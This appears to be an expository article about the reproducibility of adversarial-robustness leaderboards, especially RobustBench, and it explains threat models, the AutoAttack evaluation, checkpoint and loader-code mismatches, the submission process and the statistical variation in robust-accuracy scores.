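# Reproducibility of adversarial-robustness leaderboards and mismatches between released checkpoints and their code

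## What a robustness leaderboard measures and what reproducing it means

An adversarial-robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks machine-learning models by how often they give the right answer on inputs deliberately altered to make them fail. Most of the models are image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The best-known leaderboard is RobustBench, which Croce, Flammarion and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name.

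Researchers cite the scores as the state of the art and download the ranked models to test new attacks or build new defences. Both uses assume that the score, the trained weights and the code that runs them match, but often nobody has checked this. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests use mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets.

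### Threat models and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The threat model defines how much the attacker may change the input. Without such a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and call the result a failure. RobustBench's main table uses the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and lets the attacker change each colour value of every pixel by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale used in image files. This limit is usually written ℓ∞ = 8/255, because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest single component. Another RobustBench table limits the ℓ2 norm of the change (the square root of the summed squares) to 0.5, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

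A threat model also covers what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the defence, including its architecture and weights. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a robustness claim without a stated threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Scores under different threat models are not comparable, and threat models can differ slightly even within one table. RobustBench marks several entries as using a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

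Each entry carries two main numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Carlini and colleagues want it alongside any robustness figure, because a defence that badly damages ordinary performance may be useless where attacks are rare. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit. Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to image x, let x₁ to xₙ be the test images with true classes y₁ to yₙ, and let Δ be the set of changes that the threat model allows. Then

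> robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A single harmful δ costs the model the whole image. Making no change at all is one of the allowed changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

A model's clean accuracy can be far higher than its robust accuracy. As of April 2026, the top entry in the main table had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The bottom entry, a network with ordinary training and no defence, had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

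The formula takes the worst case over δ but averages over images, and the average can hide inputs on which the model is weak. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) compares ordinary test images with probe inputs chosen to expose failures. For all three defences studied, attacks with the same budget succeeded far more often on the probes.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

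Trying every δ is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to 8 whole steps in either direction, there are as many as 17 to the power 3,072 combinations. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy under such limits is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no efficient general method is known.

Testers search for a small change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the error, brings the result back within the limit on the size of the change if necessary, and repeats. If the search finds a change that causes a misclassification, the model is not robust on that image. Otherwise the image counts as robust, although a better search might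 have succeeded.

This means the measured share of robust images can be too high but not too low. An image that withstands every allowed change also withstands the changes the attack tried, so the survivors include every truly robust image. This holds only if the attack stays inside the limit and runs on the model in question. Attacking the wrong file gives an upper bound on that file's robustness, but no bound for the model in the paper.

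In the guide to the RobustBench software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test one downloaded model on 50 images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack and 29 (58%) under a plain PGD attack. They then run two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the fixed set that RobustBench applies to every model in its tables for bounded perturbations. The first fools the model on 19 of the 46 images, and the second fools it on one more. That leaves 26 correct, or 52%, so the model's true robust accuracy on those 50 images is 52% or lower.

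*MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) publicly invited attacks on a single fixed network that reads handwritten digits. A one-step attack left the network with 96.36% accuracy. PGD with 100 steps lowered that to 92.52%, and 50 restarts from random starting points lowered it to 89.62%. By August 2021 the best submission had reached 88.00%. The weights never changed, so the entire drop of more than eight points came from differences in the attacks.

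For some networks, robust accuracy can also be bounded from below with certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no allowed change to a given image alters the network's answer. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of the ranking because they often underestimate robustness badly, especially for models that weren't trained to be provably robust. For one entry in the main table, a proof guarantees 32.24% robust accuracy and the best attack leaves 32.64%, so the true value lies within a 0.4-point range. That model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For most entries, the lower bound is unknown. RobustBench therefore ranks by best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any accepted attack has produced.

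### What a checkpoint leaves out

Training a neural network means adjusting a long list of numbers called weights. A checkpoint is a file that stores the weights at one point in training. One run can produce many checkpoints. The training script for the MNIST challenge, for example, saves them at regular intervals. "The model from the paper" can therefore be ambiguous even if nobody has made a mistake.

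A checkpoint's weights can be used only with loader code that builds the architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into), reads the file and prepares the input. Croce and colleagues found it slow to gather other groups' checkpoints into the Model Zoo, RobustBench's downloadable collection. They attribute this partly to small variations in architecture and custom input normalisation.

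Some networks expect pixel values between 0 and 1, while others expect those values after normalisation, which subtracts an average and divides by a measure of spread. If the loader code omits this step for a network that needs it, the program may well run without an error message but compute a different function from the one the authors tested. Normalisation can also cause mistakes in the attack. If the spread is 0.25 and the tester applies the 8/255 limit to the normalised values instead of the raw ones, the attacker can change each raw value by only 2/255, and the model will look far more robust than it is.

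Numerical libraries and graphics processors can round differently, so the same weights and code can give very slightly different outputs on two machines. This usually has little effect, but it can change the predicted class of an image close to the boundary between two classes.

### Re-run, re-evaluation and retraining

"Reproducible" is used loosely in this field. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, gives its top reproducibility rating to work whose code, data and configuration files are public, even if nobody has obtained the same number again. A conference checklist reprinted in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) accepts either a released checkpoint or detailed instructions, although these let a reader check quite different things.

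A re-run tests the same checkpoint with the same attack, so it checks only whether the published number belongs to the published file and code. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) gives a recent example from a related subject, methods for making a model forget part of its training data. It covers 263 released checkpoints, and its procedure for a single release includes checking that the files as shipped reproduce the published figures.

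A re-evaluation tests the same checkpoint with a different attack, usually a stronger one. If the score falls, the original score was a loose upper bound on the model's robustness, but there may be nothing wrong with the checkpoint file.

Retraining tests the method by using the published training code to produce a new checkpoint and checking whether it scores about as well as the old one. The new weights will normally differ from the old ones because training involves random choices.

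A leaderboard entry can pass one test of reproducibility and fail another. In an invented example, a group publishes a defence with 60% robust accuracy and uploads the checkpoint. A second laboratory repeats the original attack on that checkpoint and also gets 60%, so the entry passes a re-run. A stronger attack on the same checkpoint then lowers robust accuracy to 41%, so the entry fails re-evaluation. If the group had instead accidentally uploaded a checkpoint from an earlier training run, the re-run might give 48%, while a laboratory that retrained the model from the published code might still get 60% with the original attack. In that case, the method is as good as the paper reported, but the public entry is wrong because it contains the wrong checkpoint.

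Comparisons of reported and re-measured robust accuracy often mix the effect of a stronger attack with differences in the test images or the model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% for a model by Rice and colleagues, and 53.42% when measured with AutoAttack. The stronger attack may explain only part of this 4.58-point gap because, according to AutoAttack's documentation, the reported figures in its tables may come from a subset of the test images or from a different model trained with the same defence.

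### The 2019 norm on released models

To remove this ambiguity, authors could follow the 2019 advice of Carlini and colleagues and release the same source code and trained weights they evaluated in the paper, except for differences that the underlying numerical software makes unavoidable. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because with any other model "any comparisons against the paper may not be identical". A team that attacks a substitute checkpoint and finds 40% robust accuracy where the paper reported 60% cannot tell whether it has a better attack or a worse model.

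An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail of a defence, so the released code serves as the definitive description. Releasing the weights helps because some researchers cannot afford to train the model themselves. Missing code also slows evaluation. When three researchers examined the defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them.

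This was advice, and it came with no means of enforcement.

### Leaderboards before RobustBench

Madry's group came closest to meeting the norm, in a contest that ranked attacks instead of defences. For the MNIST challenge and a sister contest on photographs, *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), the organisers published the training code and architecture but at first kept the weights secret. For MNIST they also posted a SHA-256 digest of the weights file, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if the file changes at all, so that people could later confirm that the released file was the one they had attacked. The contests were limited by how few models they covered. Croce and colleagues observe that researchers had come to test new attacks mainly on public models from Madry's group and one other group, two models per dataset, and that some attacks may already have overfitted to them. In a 2021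 version of their paper, they put the gap between the best and second-best attacks on Madry's CIFAR-10 model at 0.03 points.

DeepSec, a platform from 2019, reimplemented 16 attacks and 13 defences in one piece of software. The RobustBench paper criticises it for averaging over attacks when a real attacker would pick the most effective one, for testing defences under threat models they had not been trained for, and for allowing excessively large changes to images. These points come from *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019), which also reports problems more directly related to files and code. DeepSec's version of Madry's training method used a small network, mixed unaltered images into the training and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83, so the score listed under Madry's name belonged to a different model. One of the reimplemented attacks succeeded 30.4%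 of the time, while Carlini's own implementation reached 66% on the same network. Readers could not tell whether the scores were too high or too low overall, because errors in implementing a defence make it look less robust than it is, while errors in implementing an attack make the defences tested against it look more robust.

The website robust-ml, by contrast, listed open-source defences without rebuilding them, giving their threat models and claims alongside third-party analyses. Since it ran no baseline attack, it depended on volunteers to evaluate the defences. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues say that these evaluations arrived too rarely to keep the site comprehensive. They add that adaptive attacks, each designed for one defence, take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

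RobustBench grew out of the table that Croce and Hein published with AutoAttack. They ran the same four attacks on 49 models without random components. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 points. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein tested the original models where they could get them and otherwise retrained from the authors' code; several authors did not reply or could supply neither. Some rows are therefore evidence about the original model and others about a training method, and the documentation records which is which. RobustBench mentions only one shortcoming of the table, that nobody actively maintains it any more. RobustBench took over the table's role and added conditions for entry, including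 that authors share their checkpoints.

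## How a model gets onto the leaderboard and what the maintainers check

For a new RobustBench entry, Croce and colleagues require a model that meets certain restrictions on how it computes its answer, a publicly available paper describing the technique, and the checkpoint. A preprint counts as a paper, and in April 2026 the main table listed a preprint server as the venue for 25 of its 99 rows. Authors do not have to supply training code, so the maintainers can score a checkpoint but have no routine way to check how the authors produced it.

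### Which models may enter

The restrictions exist because the same attack has to work on every entry. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, and a third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. All three follow the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. The last, Square Attack, is a "black-box" attack, which tries random changes using only the model's outputs. Some defences make the gradients useless without making the model much harder to fool, which makes the measured robust accuracy far too high.

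RobustBench requires models to have gradients that are generally not zero. Some defences round each colour value to one of a few levels before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gradient-based attacks such as PGD have no direction to follow, even if a slightly larger change within the limit would fool the network. Testers can use attacks that need no gradients, but these work less well. They can also replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA is hard to standardise because somebody has to choose the approximation for each defence.

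The forward pass, the calculation that turns an image into a class, must also be deterministic. If a model adds random noise, its gradients vary from run to run and standard attacks become much less effective. Attackers usually respond by averaging over many random draws, but Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues in which this was not enough. Randomness also means that the formula for robust accuracy no longer gives a single value, because a model may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

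Finally, the model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for an artificial image that resembles the input and classifies that image instead. To attack such a model with gradients, a tester has to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of the search. This is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so testers usually have to design a special attack.

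These rules exclude some promising work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomisation can improve robustness, that some certificates depend on it, and that the rules could discourage research on the excluded defences. They preferred that risk to a leaderboard without restrictions and with badly overestimated scores, and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests for such models appear. AutoAttack prints a warning when a model seems to break a rule, so enforcement does not depend entirely on someone reading the code.

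### What the authors submit

Authors begin by testing the model themselves. The RobustBench software includes a function called `benchmark`, which runs AutoAttack on a model and returns its clean and robust accuracy. In the example for CIFAR-10 in the software guide, Croce and colleagues run it on all 10,000 test images. The function can also write the result to a short record in JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields. The guide uses the model by Rice and colleagues as its example, under the identifier Rice2020Overfitting:

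| Field | Value | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| clean_acc | 85.34 | the software |
| autoattack_acc | 53.42 | the software |
| reported | 58 | a person |
| dataset | cifar10 | a person |
| eps (perturbation limit) | 8/255 | a person |
| architecture | WideResNet-34-20 | a person |
| additional_data | false | a person |
| number_forward_passes | 1 | a person |
| name, authors, venue, link | details of the paper | a person |

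The software fills in only the two accuracies it has measured. Somebody types in everything else, including the dataset and perturbation limit the software has just used. The record has no field for a fingerprint of the checkpoint, the AutoAttack version, or an explanation of any difference between the reported and measured figures.

Mistakes in the hand-typed fields can reach the published table. Version 1.1 of the software included a correction to the fields for additional training data, according to *Recent Releases of robustbench*, a page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

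The authors then open an issue, which is a public request on the code-hosting site GitHub, using the "New Model(s)" template. In August 2024 the GitHub user mrteymoorian (2024), in *[New Model] &lt;Amini2024MeanSparse&gt;* submitted five models from one paper this way. For each model, the form listed the architecture, dataset, threat model, both accuracies, the evaluation method and a link to the checkpoint and code. It also had tick boxes for inclusion in the Model Zoo, support for the architecture, and the licence. Three days later a maintainer replied, promising to look at the submission in the next few days.

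One of the five was an update to a model already on the leaderboard, with a claimed robust accuracy of 72.78%. The April 2026 RobustBench table lists 72.08% under AutoAttack for the entry with that architecture. The row doesn't identify the file, so a reader cannot tell whether the maintainers measured a lower score on the new file or the row still describes the old one.

Authors who want to add a model to the Model Zoo themselves also open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the RobustBench code. The pull request contains the loader code and the Google Drive ID of the checkpoint. A standard network that takes raw pixel values needs only a few lines of loader code. Rice2020Overfitting needs more because it takes normalised input. Its loader code builds a WideResNet-34-20 network, subtracts 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465 from the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and divides the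 results by 0.2471, 0.2435 and 0.2616.

These six numbers come from the loader code. The model normalises its inputs internally, so AutoAttack correctly applies the 8/255 limit to the raw pixel values.

### What the maintainers run

The maintainers rerun the standard evaluation themselves, usually on different machines from the authors', to check that the result is reproducible. This can reveal a mistyped score or a file that does not perform as claimed. A tiny discrepancy does not necessarily indicate an error, because AutoAttack makes random choices and software versions differ.

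A single evaluation can take many hours. Croce and colleagues report 11.8 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics processor for a CIFAR-10 model with about 63% robust accuracy, and 15.1 hours for a model in the ℓ2 table. AutoAttack stops on an image as soon as it finds an adversarial example, so robust models take longer than weak ones, and larger networks also take longer. The maintainers run the evaluations on their research groups' own servers. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, they test models on a fixed random sample of 5,000 images because all 50,000 would take too long.

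The software also includes automatic tests, but those Croce and colleagues describe measure only clean accuracy. A quick test can check whether a model classifies more than, say, 70% of 200 images correctly. A slower one compares clean accuracy on 10,000 images with the figure in the JSON record.

Checking clean accuracy is a good way to detect some kinds of broken loader code. In May 2021 the maintainers fixed loader code that had failed to rescale a CIFAR-100 model's input to the range −1 to 1. The release notes at Ecosyste.ms say this error caused poor accuracy. They also made `benchmark` warn users who have left a model in training mode, in which some layers work differently.

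These tests are much less useful if somebody swaps in a checkpoint with similar clean accuracy but different robustness. Even the undefended network at the bottom of the main table would easily pass the quick test. Detecting such a swap requires rerunning the attack.

### Private checkpoints and unverified entries

Authors must share the checkpoint with the maintainers but do not have to make it public. To keep it private, they use the same template and send the file by email. The maintainers then add the model to the leaderboard but leave it out of the Model Zoo and do not share the file.

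The maintainers may also list a model temporarily without its checkpoint if its authors have run AutoAttack themselves. Croce and colleagues say they will mark such entries as unverified and reserve the right to remove them if the checkpoint does not arrive, but they give no deadline. An unverified score comes only from the authors' own evaluation, whereas at least one other group has run the attack on a private checkpoint.

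No note in the April 2026 table describes an entry as unverified. The table also has no column for whether a checkpoint is public, so readers have to look for the model in the Model Zoo.

### Reading one row

The eleventh row of the April 2026 table belongs to a model by Rebuffi and colleagues. Its columns contain the following:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rank | 11 |
| Method | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* |
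| Standard accuracy | 92.23% |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 66.58% |
| Best known robust accuracy | 66.56% |
| AutoAttack evaluation potentially unreliable | no |
| Extra data | yes |
| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16 |
| Venue | preprint, March 2021 |

The method column lists each model's paper title, and one paper can have several models. The paper by Rebuffi and colleagues has five rows. Two of them are WideResNet-70-16 models trained on different data, with best known robust accuracies of 66.56% and 64.20%, so citing "the WideResNet-70-16 from Rebuffi and colleagues" does not identify a single checkpoint.

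RobustBench calls clean accuracy "standard accuracy". The best known robust accuracy is 0.02 percentage points lower than the AutoAttack figure, a difference of two of the 10,000 test images, because the authors added the MultiTargeted attack to their own evaluation. The Model Zoo table shows only the best known figure, so the AutoAttack column on the leaderboard is the right comparison for anyone who downloads a checkpoint from the Model Zoo and runs AutoAttack.

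A model's rank also depends on the other entries. In 2021 this row ranked first with the same three accuracies.

"Extra data" means additional real images, which make it easier to reach high clean and robust accuracy. Synthetic images from a generative model do not count, so the table lists the top-ranked model as having no extra data, although it used 300 million synthetic images.

The reliability column comes from AutoAttack's comparison of its white-box, gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, which is black-box. A white-box attack has access to everything a black-box attack does, and more, so the black-box attack should not do much better. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably misleading, and AutoAttack raises a flag.

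Croce and colleagues introduced this flag after testing a model by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 additional points. The full AutoAttack left the model with 18.50% robust accuracy, compared with 52.4% in the original paper. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of a single run, the figure fell to 7.40%.

In April 2026, two rows had the flag, 65 did not, and 32 were marked "Unknown". All the dated "Unknown" rows are from 2021 or earlier, so the maintainers probably tested those models before the flag existed. A model without the flag can still have an unreliable score. For example, a model built with MeanSparse had no flag even though an attack adapted to it lowered its robust accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%.

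### Rows without a public file

The main leaderboard had 99 rows in April 2026, while the corresponding Model Zoo table had 76 in May. All 23 models missing from the Model Zoo have a venue from 2021 or earlier, and only four of them rank above 76th. Every later entry has a public checkpoint in the Model Zoo. The gap was almost the same in 2021, at 24, when the leaderboard had 63 models and the Model Zoo had 39.

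Croce and colleagues say a model may be missing from the Model Zoo because they have not yet added it or because its authors do not want it there. Readers cannot tell which reason applies to a particular leaderboard entry. Some models may also have been missing because, in 2021, the Model Zoo accepted only models written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

A model that is missing from the Model Zoo may still be public elsewhere. Row 79, for example, cites the paper in which Madry's group introduced its training method, and the group has released CIFAR-10 weights. An outsider could run AutoAttack on those weights and compare the results with the 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy in the table. If both numbers matched, the file would very probably be the right one, but a mismatch could come from the wrong file, faulty loader code or an error in the table.

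If no public checkpoint exists, an outsider can still check whether the method described in the paper meets the restrictions and compare the paper's score with the leaderboard's. Where training code is available, they can also retrain the model. They cannot re-run the evaluation of the listed checkpoint, look for mistakes in how its weights are loaded, or test it with newer attacks. The best known accuracy therefore stays the same until someone with access to the file tests it again. Of the 23 missing models, 21 also have "Unknown" in the reliability column, so outsiders do not have the automatic warning either.

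The oldest rows in RobustBench came from AutoAttack's table, which mixed original and retrained models, and the RobustBench table has no column to tell them apart.

### Hosting and maintenance

The Model Zoo's checkpoints are stored on Google Drive. In 2021 Croce and colleagues kept them in their own account so that they would stay available. The files took up about 24 GB, and a 100 GB plan cost 2 US dollars a month. GitHub hosted the website and code for free. Across all datasets and threat models, the Model Zoo tables grew from 89 entries in 2021 to 206 in May 2026, with some checkpoints appearing in more than one table.

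Authors who submit their own pull request enter the Google Drive ID themselves, so the entry may, at least at first, point to a file that they can delete or replace.

In the guide, Croce and colleagues warn that automatic checkpoint downloads may fail with the stable release, version 1.0 from November 2021, and recommend installing the latest code directly from GitHub. Someone trying to repeat an old result is more likely to get the checkpoint with the latest code, but the maintainers can change that code at any time, whereas everyone who installs version 1.0 gets the same loader code.

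Maintenance appears to have slowed. In data that Ecosyste.ms collected at the end of August 2025, the last code change was on 31 March 2025. Version 1.1.1 was released on the Python Package Index on 11 April 2025 and was still the latest version there in May 2026. No row in the April 2026 table lists a venue later than 2024.

In June 2025 the RobustBench home page still advertised more than 120 models on the leaderboard and more than 80 in the Model Zoo, the same figures as in the 2021 paper. The maintainers had not archived the project, and an activity summary published with a copy of the guide by Croce and colleagues listed ten code pushes and 21 issue events in one year, but none of these records shows a new entry after spring 2025. Papers that cite the top row as the state of the art in late 2026 may therefore be about two years out of date.

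### What the process does not verify

The maintainers do not check whether the published training code produces the checkpoint, which is the most important gap in their checks. The authors may have used different settings from those in the paper, fixed a bug after training or chosen the best of several runs. In each case, the maintainers' re-run of the evaluation would still confirm the checkpoint's score.

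Croce and colleagues want the leaderboard to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models. A high score can be evidence for an idea only if the weights came from training with that idea. The origin of the weights matters much less to researchers who just need a robust network to test a new attack on.

Retraining every submission would be a heavy burden for a volunteer project that runs on university servers. The top-ranked model needed 300 million synthetic images, and a fair test of its method would need several training runs. But the maintainers could require authors to publish training code, so that others could at least try to retrain the models.

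The maintainers also have to trust authors about the training data, because weights don't come with a list of the training images. The CIFAR-10 test images are public, so a group could accidentally train on some of them. Clean and robust accuracy would then probably both be too high, and repeating the attack on the same test images would not reveal the mistake.

Authors sometimes claim a leaderboard rank for scores that the maintainers have not checked. In *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a method that sets small values inside an existing network to zero. They apply it to a checkpoint from the Model Zoo and claim the best robust accuracy "on the RobustBench leaderboard". One of their tables lists the new model, marked with a star, above the three highest entries of the time. It shows a robust accuracy of 71.70% for the new model and 71.07% for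 the highest of those entries.

This was the authors' own AutoAttack result, though a reader could easily take it as certification by RobustBench. The April 2026 leaderboard has no row for their paper. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee that even a listed model is safe to deploy.

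## How much a score moves when the same file is tested again

A single command in the RobustBench software repeats the evaluation of a checkpoint from the Model Zoo. The new score may well differ from the leaderboard score in the second decimal place, which is harmless. Chance doesn't produce a gap of two or three points when the checkpoint, attack and test images are the same. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how AutoAttack works and how much each source of variation can change the score.

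### AutoAttack's four attacks in order

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and counts an image as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance, so testers have nothing to tune.

The first attack, APGD-CE, is a form of PGD that tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the perturbation limit to explore the allowed region and using smaller steps later to refine the result. It checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57 and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found.

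Attacks that use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can fail when a classifier's scores are large. The classifier converts its score for each class into a probability. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every classification unchanged, but it can push the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found that the gradients of a model by Atzmon and colleagues were almost all zero. APGD-CE alone left that model with 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%.

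The second attack, targeted APGD-DLR, uses the same rule for step sizes with a different loss. It aims at one wrong class at a time and works through nine of them. That covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10. For datasets with more classes, it uses the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. Write z_y for the score of the correct class, z_t for the score of the target class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Then

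> loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

If the four highest scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with 5 for the correct class and 3 for the target, the loss is −2/4.5, or about −0.44. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/450, which is the same number, so rescaling no longer disables the attack. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, this attack alone lowered robust accuracy to 41.16%.

The third attack, targeted FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image from the correct class to a target class, again for nine targets. It succeeds if that change is within the limit. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake.

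On the model by Rice and colleagues, the four attacks left 57.00%, 53.43%, 53.83% and 61.37% robust accuracy when run separately, and 53.42% when combined. The difference between the second attack and the full set was one image in 10,000. Combining the attacks matters more for some other models. On one by Wang and Zhang, the best single attack left 31.19% and all four together left 29.35%, because the attacks succeeded on different images.

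Two results reported as "AutoAttack accuracy" may come from different tests. According to *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the software's documentation, they switched two of the four attacks, APGD-DLR and FAB, to their targeted versions in August 2020. The change can be large for a single attack. For example, on a model by Kim and Wang, robust accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted APGD-DLR and 35.93% under the targeted version. The software also has a "plus" version that needs more computation, a "rand" version that runs only two attacks, and a "custom" version that lets the tester choose the attacks.

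### The black-box warning

AutoAttack issues its reliability warning if Square Attack, which runs last, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. That is 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 10 of the 5,000 ImageNet images. Scores usually vary far less than this between runs, so random variation will rarely trigger the warning.

Croce and colleagues based the rule on one CIFAR-10 defence, k-Winners-Take-All by Xiao and colleagues, and it may not suit every dataset. When Croce and Hein tested nine models for MNIST digits, Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine. The network from Madry's group kept 88.56% accuracy under Square Attack and 90.57% under the best gradient-based attack. A warning about an MNIST model might therefore be little evidence about that model's own defence. RobustBench has no MNIST table, so this doesn't affect its rankings.

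### New seeds

AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks start from random points within the limit, and its Square Attack proposes random changes. A number called the random seed determines these choices. The software picks a different seed for each attack unless the tester fixes one.

To measure the effect, Croce and colleagues ran the full evaluation with four seeds on each of four models:

| Dataset and limit | Model | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Hours per run |
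|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Gowal and colleagues | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Wu and colleagues | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Salman and colleagues | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 |

The standard deviation is the typical distance between one run's score and the average. The largest standard deviation, 0.018 points, is equivalent to fewer than two images in 10,000. Four runs give only a rough estimate, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that model is still below 0.07 points. More runs would have taken a lot of computing time, since these 16 already took about 140 hours on a graphics processor.

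Published scores also differ little from the averages of repeated runs. The leaderboard lists 62.80% under AutoAttack for the model by Gowal and colleagues, 0.02 points below the average of the four runs. The AutoAttack documentation lists 28.86% for the model by Wu and colleagues, 0.02 points above that model's average.

Scores vary more for models with random components, which RobustBench excludes. Croce and Hein tested nine configurations of such defences five times each and found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.85 points. The two largest values came from a defence so slow that they tested it on only 1,000 images.

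A fixed seed makes a run easier to repeat but does not make the score more accurate. If an attack is too weak for a model, it will probably be too weak with every seed.

### New software versions

When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to the benchmark, they noticed that the same model's clean accuracy could differ by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images, between versions of PyTorch and torchvision, its companion library for images. They suspected small changes in the functions that prepare the images, such as resizing. They saw no similar problem with the other datasets.

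They responded by requiring PyTorch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2, and argued that other versions should not affect the ranking or the overall level of robustness. That is plausible for models several points apart, but a difference of eight images could easily reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores. The 0.16-point figure is for clean accuracy, and they gave none for robust accuracy.

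### Other test images

Seeds and software affect a re-run on the same images. A separate uncertainty comes from the choice of images. If the test images are a random sample of pictures of the same kind, a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much:

> standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a robust accuracy score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of images. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model scores 73.71% on 10,000 images, so its standard error is √(0.7371 × 0.2629 / 10,000), or about 0.44 points. Two standard errors either way give a range of about 72.8% to 74.6%. A score of 59.68% on the 5,000 ImageNet images has a standard error of about 0.69 points.

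This sampling error is more than 20 times as large as the variation between seeds, but it doesn't apply when someone tests the same checkpoint again on the same 10,000 images. The two scores should be almost identical, so sampling error can't explain a half-point gap.

Sampling matters when the original authors tested on fewer images. With 1,000 images, the standard error for a score near 50% is about 1.6 points. In their 2020 paper, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% for a model by Engstrom and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

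### Comparing two models on the same images

These standard errors alone can't show whether one model is better than another, because the models are tested on the same images. In RobustBench's April 2026 table, the fourth-ranked model has 71.07% robust accuracy and the fifth has 70.69%, a gap of 0.38 points, or 38 images. Each score has a standard error of about 0.45 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, the gap would have a standard error of 0.64 points and would look like noise.

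Both models are tested on the same images, and some images are hard for almost every model. An unlucky choice of test images would therefore probably lower both scores together and change the gap between them much less. A paired comparison accounts for this by ignoring the images on which the models agree. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the second gets right. The gap is b − c images, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c) images.

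The two scores fix b − c at 38 but do not determine b + c. The first two rows of this table use invented counts, and the third shows what to expect if the models' mistakes were unrelated:

| Overlap between the models' mistakes | Only fourth-ranked model correct | Only fifth-ranked model correct | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 138 | 100 | 0.15 points | 2.5 |
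| Moderate | 838 | 800 | 0.40 points | 0.9 |
| No more than chance | 2,083 | 2,045 | 0.64 points | 0.6 |

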